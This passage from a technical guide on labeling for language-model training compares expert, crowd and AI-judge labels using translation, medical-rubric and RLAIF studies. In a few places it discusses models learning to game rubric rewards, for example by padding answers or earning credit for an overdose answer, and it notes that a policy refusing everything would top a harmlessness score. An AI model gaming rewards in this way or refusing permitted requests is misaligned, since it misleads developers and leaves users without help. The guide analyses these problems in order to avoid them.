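This is the same as (2p − 1)² = 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46. So 2p − 1 is 0.678, and p is about 0.84. (The other solution, 0.16, would mean that experts are usually wrong.) If the cheap rater is right with probability q, then

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70

which is the same as (2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 0.40. Dividing 0.40 by 0.678 gives 0.59 for 2q − 1, so q is about 0.79. The expert is right about 84% of the time and the cheap rater about 79%. Even a flawless rater would agree with one of these experts on only 84% of pairs.

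These accuracy estimates can be badly wrong if raters make the same errors. Suppose smooth writing leads everyone, experts included, to choose the worse output on 10% of pairs. All raters agree on those pairs, so they must agree less on the others to produce the same agreement rates of 73% and 70%. Repeating the calculation for the other 90% of pairs gives an accuracy across all pairs of about 73% for the expert and 69% for the cheap rater. The original calculation overstated both accuracies by more than 10 points, which could not be detected from the agreement rates alone.

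Errors that only the cheap raters share are easier to detect. If each cheap rater is right on 79% of pairs, their mistakes may be scattered, or they may all be wrong on the same 15% of pairs and nearly always right on the rest. In both cases, one cheap rater agrees with an expert on 70% of pairs. But a majority vote of five cheap raters would be right on about 94% of pairs if their mistakes were scattered, and on only about 85% if the mistakes were shared.

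Agreement among the cheap raters distinguishes the two cases. If their errors are independent, the rate C at which they agree with each other should satisfy

2C − 1 = (2 × 0.70 − 1)² / (2 × 0.73 − 1)

so C should be about 67%. In the example with shared mistakes, it would be about 90%. Cheap raters who agree with each other far more than the formula predicts probably share errors, or share a standard that the experts don't hold. That is a good reason to have several cheap raters in the pilot.

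### An AI judge of research reports

Cheap raters sometimes agree with experts more than experts agree with each other. Labelers did so in the Reddit project, and an AI judge did so in a small test in *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system that proposes ideas for AI research. AI agents ran preliminary experiments on the ideas and wrote reports, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged which reports were better. To check the judge, the researchers recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI, and assigned five to each of ten pairs of reports. The recruits compared the reports without knowing which method had produced the ideas.

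The judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of their judgments (95% confidence interval 54% to 80%), while experts agreed with each other on 58%. The judge also matched the majority of the five experts on eight of the ten pairs. Under the assumptions above, experts who agree with each other on 58% of pairs are each right about 70% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with them on 70%. By the same algebra, a judge that agrees with them on 68% would be right 95% of the time.

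Ten pairs are far too few to show that the judge is better than an expert. The interval includes 58%, so the judge may have agreed with experts no more than they agreed with each other. At the interval's lower end, the judge would be right only 60% of the time, and the upper end is higher than the assumptions allow for any judge. The judge and the experts may also share errors, such as a liking for reports that look thorough. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work and develops commercial tools of this kind. The test still gives some support for using this judge on similar reports.

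### Formal tests for AI judges

Statistical tests can make the decision less arbitrary. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that leaves out one human rater at a time and checks, for each item, whether the AI judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. The AI beats the rater if it matches or exceeds the rater's agreement on enough items, after an allowance for the higher cost of human labels. It passes if it beats at least half of the raters. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

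Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, so an AI judge can be somewhat worse than the experts and still pass. Their results also show why a pilot should report each criterion separately. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on color features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry.

This test requires the same people to label every item, which is hard to arrange on a crowd platform where workers come and go. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the AI's label, and measures how much agreement changes, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters and missing labels. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, the AI passes if the results show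 with enough confidence that disagreement rises by less than 10%.

Across 20 datasets, AI judges passed the test in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each judge. The outcome depended more on the task than on the model or the prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One image dataset had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human raters, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

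Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even random labels may pass when agreement is very low. The experts who judged research reports would probably fall short of this minimum. If they chose each option equally often, their 58% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.16.

Neither test can show that an AI judge matches experts unless experts supply the human labels. Calderon and colleagues warn that a developer could make an AI judge look good by comparing it with weak annotators, and Omar and colleagues note that their test can't detect errors that the AI shares with the humans. One of their datasets, MultiPref, has two crowd labels and two expert labels for each pair of outputs, so any set of three human labels includes both groups. Passing the test on MultiPref therefore means that the AI can replace a typical member of this mixed group,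 which is a lower standard than replacing an expert.

### Expert and crowd labels on the same outputs

MultiPref also allows a direct comparison of crowd workers and screened experts, which Jha published in a single-author preprint in August 2026. Both groups rated the dataset's 10,461 pairs of outputs from six models on a five-point scale. Two experts rating the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, including cases where one picked a winner and the other called a tie.

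With two raters in each group, any disagreement leaves the group without a majority, so results for the whole dataset depend on an arbitrary rule for settling splits. Jha avoided this by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed and the two crowd workers also agreed. The experts and crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because pairs on which both groups are unanimous are probably easier. On the full dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule, and was lowest when every split counted as a tie.

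It is unclear how much of this difference comes from expertise. Two pairs of experts would also disagree on some items, and a dataset with two experts per item can't show how often. The preprint's second dataset gives a hint. On 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups had some claim to expertise, yet they contradicted each other almost as often as experts and crowd workers did on MultiPref.

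The MultiPref data give no evidence that the groups disagree only on close calls. Jha sorted the comparisons by the difference in quality between the two models and found that the groups disagreed on 48.1% of the most closely matched third, 50.3% of the middle third and 51.4% of the most unequal third. These rates are about twice the 23.6% on unanimous pairs, so they must include many pairs on which a rule had to settle a split, and this may hide a real pattern.

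Each of the three AI judges agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points on pairs where the judge gave the same answer in both orders. On Jha's preselected measure, which includes all the sampled pairs, the differences were smaller (2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points), and two of the three intervals reached zero. Jha suggests that crowd labels in the judges' own training may explain this but could not check. A claim that a judge agrees with humans 80% of the time is incomplete without specifying whether those humans were experts or crowd workers.

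### Why matching rankings are not enough

Despite these disagreements, the expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in the same order, and the two groups on MT-Bench also agreed on their ranking. This was partly luck. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed each model's win rate by a few points at most, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Most neighboring models were at least 2.5 points apart, but two were only 0.8 apart and had a 38% chance of switching order. When Jha resampled the data, the two rankings differed 28% of the time.

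Rankings with more models are more fragile because neighboring models are closer together. Jha estimates a 0.86 probability that switching groups changes the ranking of ten models spread evenly over the same range, and with twenty models a change is almost certain. The estimates assume that the shifts in win rate are independent and follow a bell curve, which is hard to verify with six models.

Experts and crowd workers can rank models identically and still disagree on many individual labels. Suppose each group prefers model X to model Y on 60 of 100 prompts. Their win rates are the same, but if they preferred X on different sets of 60 prompts, they could agree on as few as 20 prompts.

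A reward model learns from individual labels, so errors that labelers share are dangerous when they follow some feature of the text. Suppose crowd workers prefer answers that state a drug dose confidently, even when the dose is wrong, and models X and Y give such answers equally often. The crowd's mistakes then help both models equally and leave their ranking unchanged. But each mistaken label raises the score that the reward model gives to confident wrong doses, and training makes the policy produce more of them. Longer training can do more damage. Jha did not train a reward model and presents this harm as a conjecture, but it follows from how the Bradley–Terry loss uses each label.

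The pilot's individual labels can help find such features. The developer can take the pairs on which cheap raters and experts chose different outputs and count how often the cheap raters chose the longer, more confident or more heavily formatted one. A share near half suggests that the feature doesn't explain the disagreement. If cheap raters chose the longer output in 80% of these pairs, they probably share a bias toward length. Experts should also read these pairs and write down what the cheap raters missed, because clearer instructions may help them catch some of it.

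## Redesigning the labeling task so that non-experts can do it

If cheap raters do badly in a pilot, a developer can change their task before paying for experts. To choose the better of two answers, a rater has to find the errors in each, judge how serious they are, and weigh them against each answer's strengths. In other labeling formats, the rater does only some of that work. Machine translation offers useful evidence because researchers have collected ratings of the same texts in several formats and from several kinds of raters.

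### Who rates translations, and in what format

WMT, a yearly conference that compares translation systems, ranked them in 2020 by having raters score each short passage from 0 to 100. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, then had other raters assess ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations. Humans produced three of the German sets and two of the English sets, and machines produced the rest.

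In the most detailed format, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlighted up to five errors per passage and gave each one a type and a severity. Apart from special weights for punctuation and for hopelessly garbled text, the score was

MQM score = 5 × (number of major errors) + 1 × (number of minor errors)

A passage with one serious mistranslation (5 points) and two clumsy phrases (1 point each) would score 7, and lower scores are better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it kept the rankings stable while still separating the systems. Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them rated each passage.

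Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professional translators rate translations on a simple scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Comparing these two groups isolates the effect of the rater, and comparing these professionals with the ones who did the MQM ratings isolates the effect of the format. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the MQM ranking, calculated from the published results.

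| Raters and format | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT raters, 0 to 100 | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Professionals reproduced the MQM ranking of translation systems almost exactly without marking any errors. Crowd workers using the same scale came close for German translations but did poorly for English ones. The choice of rater therefore mattered more for ranking systems than error marking. The comparison probably exaggerates the crowd's weakness, because each passage had three professional ratings and only one crowd rating. The crowd's average scores for the English translations were also all between 4.83 and 5.11, so small random variations could change the order.

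The WMT raters for German were researchers and translators, yet their ranking of the systems matched MQM less well than the crowd's did. They supplied fewer than half as many ratings per passage and rated different documents for different systems. The way the organizers collected these scores may have reduced accuracy more than the crowd's lack of training did.

The rankings of one human translation show a kind of error that more ratings would not fix. Linguists had reworded the translation to differ as much as possible from the usual phrasing. The WMT raters placed it last of ten and the crowd placed it fifth, behind two machines, but both groups of professionals placed it above every machine. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. If so, a model trained on their labels would learn to translate word for word.

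Error marking affected the scores of individual passages more than the ranking of systems. The professionals' simple scores and the MQM scores ranked the systems almost identically, but their correlation on individual passages was only about 0.5. The labeling format may therefore matter more for training, which uses individual labels, than for ranking systems. However, Freitag and colleagues treat MQM as the standard and did not independently test whether its passage scores are more accurate.

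### Marking errors without specialist training

MQM requires raters who know its long list of error types. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler format in *Error Span Annotation*. The rater highlights each problem in the translation, marks it as minor or major without naming its type, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100 with the highlights still visible. A special tag records omissions, which leave nothing in the translation to highlight.

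Kocmi and colleagues tested error span annotation on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human. Eight bilingual people used it in one trial and ten translators in another. Ten professionals with MQM experience rated the same material with MQM. The benchmark was an earlier, independent set of MQM ratings. Of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 sets of translations, error span annotation and the new MQM ratings each put 74 in the same order as the benchmark. Earlier WMT scores, from raters who had not marked errors first, matched the benchmark less well.

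The simpler format also reduced labor costs to about 35% of MQM's, because raters typically took 34 seconds per passage instead of 49 and earned half as much per hour as the MQM specialists.

Error span annotation might help cheap raters agree with experts mainly by making quality easier to see, because raters have to look for errors and highlight them before they form an overall opinion. Their final score still matters, since the rankings became less accurate when Kocmi and colleagues calculated scores from the highlights alone. One reason may be that a single mistake can need two highlights, as when correcting a German verb also means changing its auxiliary.

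Highlighting does not help a rater recognize an error. Raters using the simpler format marked only about 29% of the errors in the benchmark. But the specialists who repeated MQM marked only 32%, so raters probably missed errors more from a lack of thoroughness than from a lack of knowledge. The system rankings were still reliable, presumably because raters missed errors in every system's work. Missed errors do more harm in training than in ranking, because the model gets no signal to avoid an error that nobody marks.

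The study also provides little evidence about laypeople, because all of its raters were native German speakers who were either bilingual or professional translators. It covered only one language pair. WMT also used professional translators when it adopted the format in 2024, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). Error span annotation has therefore removed the need for MQM training, but raters still need to know both languages well.

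A poor format can hide errors even from qualified raters. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that raters who see isolated sentences can't detect errors that appear only in context. For example, a company's name might be translated differently in the first and third paragraphs. Both translation studies above showed raters whole documents. A developer who cuts long answers into pieces to make labeling easier should check that the pieces can be judged separately.

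### Criteria that physicians write once

With error marking, the rater still has to notice what is wrong. With a rubric, an expert instead writes down in advance what a good answer must contain or avoid, and a cheap rater, usually an AI judge, checks each criterion. The expert is paid once per criterion, however many answers the judge checks.

Medicine is a good place to use rubrics, because lay preferences match physicians' preferences only loosely. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 medical questions from public datasets, where the preference labels came mostly from ordinary users, and had three physicians compare each pair of answers again. The physicians matched the original labels on 60% to 64% of pairs. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. If errors are independent and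 symmetric, as in the pilot calculation, a physician is right about 82% of the time and a user between 66% and 72%. The users' labels carry information about medical quality, but less than a physician's. Some of the difference may also come from users who wanted something other than the best medical advice.

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections is worth 7 points under one criterion. Under another, recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose is worth −8. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is used to check which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

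OpenAI checked this judge against physicians. The data contain 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" from 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). The judge scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which averages how well a rater identifies met criteria and how well it identifies unmet ones. Because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, a judge that always said "met" would score only about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other. On this evidence, the judge can apply a written criterion about as well as another physician.

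That evidence covers only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, whereas most HealthBench criteria belong to a single conversation. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, provides some evidence on criteria of the second kind. A panel of physicians and three AI judges applied 1,797 criteria to answers in 200 cases. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement between GPT-5 and the panel was 0.768 on criteria for things an answer should contain and 0.920 on criteria for things it should avoid. All the answers came from one strong model, Claude Opus 4.7. If that model's answers seldom contained things they should avoid, GPT-5 had few chances to miss them.

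Physicians split on 22.5% of the HealthBench items even with written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation left out obtainable information or was ambiguously worded. Real medical uncertainty did not affect the odds. A developer can reduce some disagreement by adding the missing information and clarifying the wording, though these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

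Rubrics can be cheap to write if a model drafts them. In the work by Lyu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 drafted criteria from the physicians' majority choices, one physician suggested changes, and another checked the result until both agreed. The physicians' 632 hours reportedly cost $15,173, or about $2.16 per question. That is only 5.4 minutes per question, shared between at least two people who had to read the question, two answers and the draft, so they may not have read very closely.

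Applying the criteria costs even less. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on general instructions, with about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt on each of five passes through the data, so the AI judge applied every criterion 40 times. The judging took about 95,000 checks and cost roughly $12 in total.

### Splitting a medical answer into criteria

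*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models in medicine and science. One of its questions, about treating dangerously acidic blood, shows how a rubric works and where it can fail. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man should receive in the first four hours if he has a base deficit of 40, a measure of how far his blood chemistry is from normal. The usual formula multiplies the base deficit by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). But correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous, so the reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first.

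A language model turned this reference answer into seven criteria. In one version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and common mistakes 0.9. The reward is the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight, here 5.3:

reward = (sum of weights of criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. One simply recommends about 150 mEq over four hours, followed by new blood tests. The other lists the patient's weight and test results, notes that his condition is severe and needs careful treatment, calculates 780 mEq, and recommends giving all of it in four hours.

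| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Detailed overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | No | Yes |
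| Says that the base deficit means severe acidosis needing caution | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 36% | 38% |

The rubric supplies the missing source and shortens the checking, so a layperson who has never heard of a base deficit can easily see whether an answer recommends 150 mEq or 780. Yet the answer recommending the overdose earns the higher reward, because credit for the formula and the patient details makes up for the wrong dose. A judge that also gave credit for the calculation would raise that answer's reward to 51%.

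The same problem appears in real rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again with an AI judge. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalized it. A model trained on this kind of reward can learn to add pages of unnecessary material that make urgent advice hard to find.

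Grouping the criteria helps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the bicarbonate example, a developer could go further and give no reward to an answer that fails the dose criterion.

If a rubric is missing a criterion, no scoring rule can make up for it. Bicarbonate can lower blood potassium, which is dangerous if the patient's potassium is already low. The seven criteria don't mention potassium, so a layperson applying them, or an AI judge following them strictly, would have no reason to take points off an answer that told the doctor to ignore it. One way to find such gaps is to have a physician read some high-scoring answers without the rubric.

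### Who should write the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues compared human-written criteria with model-written ones by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on rewards from each. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and used the physicians' criteria to test the resulting models on 1,000 others. In the versions below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10 instead of adding up weights.

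| What the AI judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone added almost 8 points. It gives the judge a source they would otherwise lack, much as an answer key helps a teaching assistant grade an exam. But a reference usually gives one good answer, and a rater who relies on it may mark down a different plan that an expert would accept. It also doesn't help with errors on subjects it doesn't mention.

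When the model had a reference answer to work from, its criteria did as well as the physicians' criteria, since the 1.1-point difference is small enough to be chance. Without a reference, the model's criteria were worse by 2.8 points. This suggests that a good answer can convey an expert's knowledge as well as a list of criteria can. *RubricRAG* (2026) may explain the weaker result without a reference. It found that models writing health rubrics without examples captured some of the general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria that people had included.

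Models were not much help in anticipating mistakes. In a separate test, Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common mistakes from a set of model-written rubrics, and the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful warnings takes human experience of what goes wrong. If so, experts' time is better used listing dangerous errors than writing criteria that a model can draft from a reference.

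A serious limit of these results is that AI judges graded the trained models, and in the main experiments the judge was GPT-4o mini, which had also supplied the rewards. Although the test used physicians' criteria, no physician compared the final answers. The experiment therefore supports scoring with rubrics over unaided scoring by a judge, but it does not show that a physician would notice the difference.

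Experts can save more time by writing criteria that apply to many prompts, but the criteria can't be too general. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt. Lyu and colleagues worked with physicians to reduce their rubrics to 119 principles, sorted by features such as urgency and the user's expertise. A model then turns the relevant principles into criteria for each new question. *Health-SCORE* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports that reusable criteria can replace those people write for each question. It also notes that its simplified scoring ignores differences in how serious the criteria are, which is the same weakness that allowed the answer with the bicarbonate overdose to win.

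In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, an October 2026 paper from the investment company Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues used even less expert time. They trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: keeping the question's meaning, keeping its names and dates, making it more specific, and writing it cleanly. An AI judge scored each rewrite from 0 to 2 on every criterion, and the researchers combined the result with an automatic measure of search quality.

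Part of the benefit comes from using a graded reward instead of a pass/fail one. The training algorithm generates eight rewrites of a question and favors those that score above the group's average, so it learns nothing from a group in which all eight get the same reward. When the reward recorded only whether the search succeeded, rewards differed within 6.5% of groups. A graded measure of search quality raised this to 41.4%, and adding the experts' criteria raised it only slightly more, to about 44%.

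The main result is Recall@3, the share of questions for which one of the top three passages contains the answer. It was 74.0% with the experts' criteria and 68.0% with the success-or-failure reward, which is the improvement of "up to 6%" that Bansal and colleagues report. But leaving the question unchanged gave 71.9%, so the success-or-failure reward made retrieval worse, and most of the reported gain made up for that loss. The graded search measure also reached 71.9%, about 2 points below the experts' criteria.

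A gain of 2 points is still a good result for 100 graded examples. But it does not show that the rubric captured financial expertise, because the test used Natural Questions, a public set of general questions. The rubric's four criteria describe good search queries in any field. A rubric for pension advice would need rules about tax and eligibility, and 100 examples may not reveal enough of them.

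### Supplied sources and AI-written critiques

When there is no rubric, the developer can give raters the documents that an answer relies on. In Agnoli and colleagues' study of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, coders without clinical training checked 100 statements from health summaries against the cited web pages. One summary contained advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, and the coders could see that none of the cited pages gave that instruction. The coders and an automatic checker agreed on 81% of the statements.

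Non-experts can more easily judge whether a source supports a medical statement than whether the statement is true. But this check doesn't show whether the source is right or applies to the patient. Across the whole study, how well a summary's statements matched their sources was unrelated to its accuracy on the physicians' criteria. About a fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation, so raters had no source to check them against. Developers should therefore treat these labels as a measure of how faithfully statements follow their sources, and measure medical accuracy separately.

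An AI-written critique goes further by pointing the rater to possible errors, which makes them easier to see and faster to check. The automatic checker in the Google study is a very simple version that marks each statement as supported or unsupported without giving reasons. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with the human coders, it rejected a statement that they accepted. A rater who trusted the checker would have marked down many sound statements, but one with the source at hand could have caught the false alarms. Raters in the study did not see the checker's verdicts, so the study did not measure whether this help would have improved their judgments.

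False alarms are easier to handle than missed errors, because the rater knows where to look. If a critique misses a wrong dose, a non-expert may assume the dose is correct. A critic and a rater who share a misconception will also confirm each other's mistake. Before buying labels from raters who use critiques, a developer can run the pilot, including its planted errors, with and without the critiques.

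## Choosing between crowd labels and AI labels

The best evidence for choosing between labels from people and labels from a language model comes from the few experiments that trained similar models on each kind and compared the results. None of these experiments reports having experts in the relevant subject compare the models' outputs.

RLAIF began with *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which researchers at Anthropic trained a conversational assistant partly on its own revised answers and partly with a reward model that had learned from a mixture of human and AI preference labels. This worked better than supervised training alone. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the experiment did not compare the two kinds of label, so it left open whether AI labels could replace human ones.

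### A direct comparison on three tasks

Lee and colleagues at Google made that comparison on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and replying harmlessly to requests such as how to embezzle money. The human labels came from earlier projects. For summaries, they came from a version of Stiennon and colleagues' dataset with 92,000 comparisons. For the two dialogue tasks, they came from Anthropic, with more than 40,000 comparisons for each.

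A large version of Google's PaLM 2 model also labeled the same pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model as the policy. The two policies therefore differed almost only in the source of their labels. But the researchers chose the final version of every policy partly by asking a language model which version wrote better answers, so some AI judgment went into the human-label policies too.

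For summaries and helpful dialogue, the researchers asked the AI judge to explain which output was better, then added the explanation to the prompt before it chose. With a simple prompt, this raised agreement with the human labels from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries and from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpful dialogue. For harmlessness, showing the judge two worked examples helped more. Averaging the judge's verdicts across 16 separate explanations, a common way to make language models more reliable, lowered agreement on summaries by about 2 to 5 points.

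With the best prompt for each task, the judge agreed with the human labels on 78% of summaries, 69% of helpful replies and 72% of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in the original summary project. That comparison probably favors the judge, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident.

People then ranked the outputs of the finished policies. The table gives the win rates for summaries and helpful dialogue, with the length-corrected rates in brackets. Both policies started from the supervised model.

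| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the supervised model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against the supervised model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

This experiment did not show that either source was better. Neither of the uncorrected differences between the first two rows was statistically significant, and neither uncorrected head-to-head result differed significantly from 50%.

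Correcting for length changes the estimated size of the gain more than it changes the comparison between AI and human labels. Summaries from the trained policies averaged 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, against 132 for the supervised model. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two outputs' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. For summaries, the correction cut the amount by which each policy's win rate exceeded 50% by more than half. The corrected figures are estimates because they assume the curve captures how length affects raters' choices.

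On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement once the researchers corrected for length. Both can therefore fail on the same dataset, so similar results from the two are not evidence that either is good.

Harmlessness was the only task with a significant difference. Raters judged 88% of the replies from the policy trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the supervised model. But raters scored each reply only for harm, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%. The experiment does not show how much the more harmless policy still helped people with innocent questions.

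The raters had not supplied the training labels, so this is a test with held-out labelers, the weakest of the four kinds. Three people rated each item and agreed reasonably well, but Lee and colleagues do not say who they were or what training they had. This matters little for Reddit summaries, but the same result for tax advice would be much weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues write that trained human experts who follow strict policies should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

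The researchers also read some of the summaries themselves. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as saying that a writer was 20 years old. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that the post had not asked. In a blind check of 70 examples, raters found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, though 70 examples are too few to measure the rate of occasional errors such as invented facts.

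### Agreement with human labels as a guide

Comparing how well reward models predict new human labels can mislead a developer who is choosing between human and AI labels. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices 76.0% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 67.8%, yet raters liked the two resulting policies equally. On harmlessness, the human-label reward model was again more accurate (72.1% against 69.7%), but the policy trained with it was more harmful.

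Part of the explanation is that the human-label reward model had an easier test, because it learned from the same group of people whose choices it had to predict. It could pick up their habits as well as their judgments of quality. A policy gains little from those habits when different people evaluate it.

A comparison of two prompts for the AI judge also gave mixed results. Labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning matched human labels on 78.0% of summaries, compared with 76.1% for a simple prompt, and raters preferred the policy trained on the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time (55% after length correction). But the reward model trained on those labels was less accurate on held-out human choices, at 74.2% compared with 77.9%. Small improvements to the judge's prompt may improve the trained policy considerably, but one pair of policies isn't enough to establish that.

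### Weaker judges and direct scoring

In the main experiment, the judge was far larger than the model being trained. Lee and colleagues also tried a small judge, the same size as that model, on summaries. It was a poor judge by most measures, agreeing with human labels on only 62.7% of pairs. When the researchers swapped the order of the two outputs, it still chose the same position on 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the large judge.

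The policy trained on the small judge's labels still beat the supervised model 68% of the time, against 71% with the large judge, and both figures fell to 59% after length correction. Averaging the judge's preferences over the two orders may have made the small judge's labels usable. When the judge picks the second output both times, the average is near 50–50, so the reward model learns that the pair is about even instead of learning a false preference. The remaining signal comes mostly from pairs where the judge favored the same output in both orders.

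The small judge did better when it scored outputs directly, without a reward model. It gives each new output a probability for every score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives a summary a 6 with probability 0.2, a 7 with probability 0.5 and an 8 with probability 0.3, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The researchers rescale the scores to run from −1 to 1. Raters preferred the policy trained on these scores to the supervised model 74% of the time, and to the policy trained on the same judge's preference labels 60% of the time (56% after length correction).

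Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the judge's ratings reach the policy without passing through another model that may distort them. Second, a reward model learns from outputs of the starting policy and becomes less reliable as training changes the policy's outputs, whereas the judge rates each new output directly. However, the judge has to run throughout training, which takes a lot of compute if the judge is large.

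### A simulated crowd

Human labels worked better in another study from 2023, where crowd workers both supplied the labels and judged the results. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues built a system that imitates crowd workers so that researchers can try out training methods cheaply. It combines 13 simulated annotators, each with its own language model or prompt. For training, it also flips 25% of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. The human labels came from 16 Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers chose them from 34 applicants because they agreed with one of the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. The researchers estimated that an experiment cost $70 with simulated labels and $3,150 with human ones.

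The simulated annotators matched the majority of three workers on 65% of pairs, almost as often as another worker did (66%).

Dubois and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training methods that do well with simulated labels also do well with human ones. They trained and judged models with simulated labels, did the same with human labels, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.98, but that figure includes several models they had not trained, from GPT-4 down to a model with no instruction training. Almost any judge would put those models in the right order. Without them, the correlation was 0.94. Only four of the remaining methods learned from preference labels, and those four ranked in the same order both times, which would happen by chance once in 24 tries.

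A developer choosing labels for a finished product needs a different comparison, where people judge models trained on each kind of label. Dubois and colleagues did this on a smaller scale by having crowd workers compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training after the supervised stage | Win rate among crowd workers |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
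| Simulated labels with random flips | 43% |
| Labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
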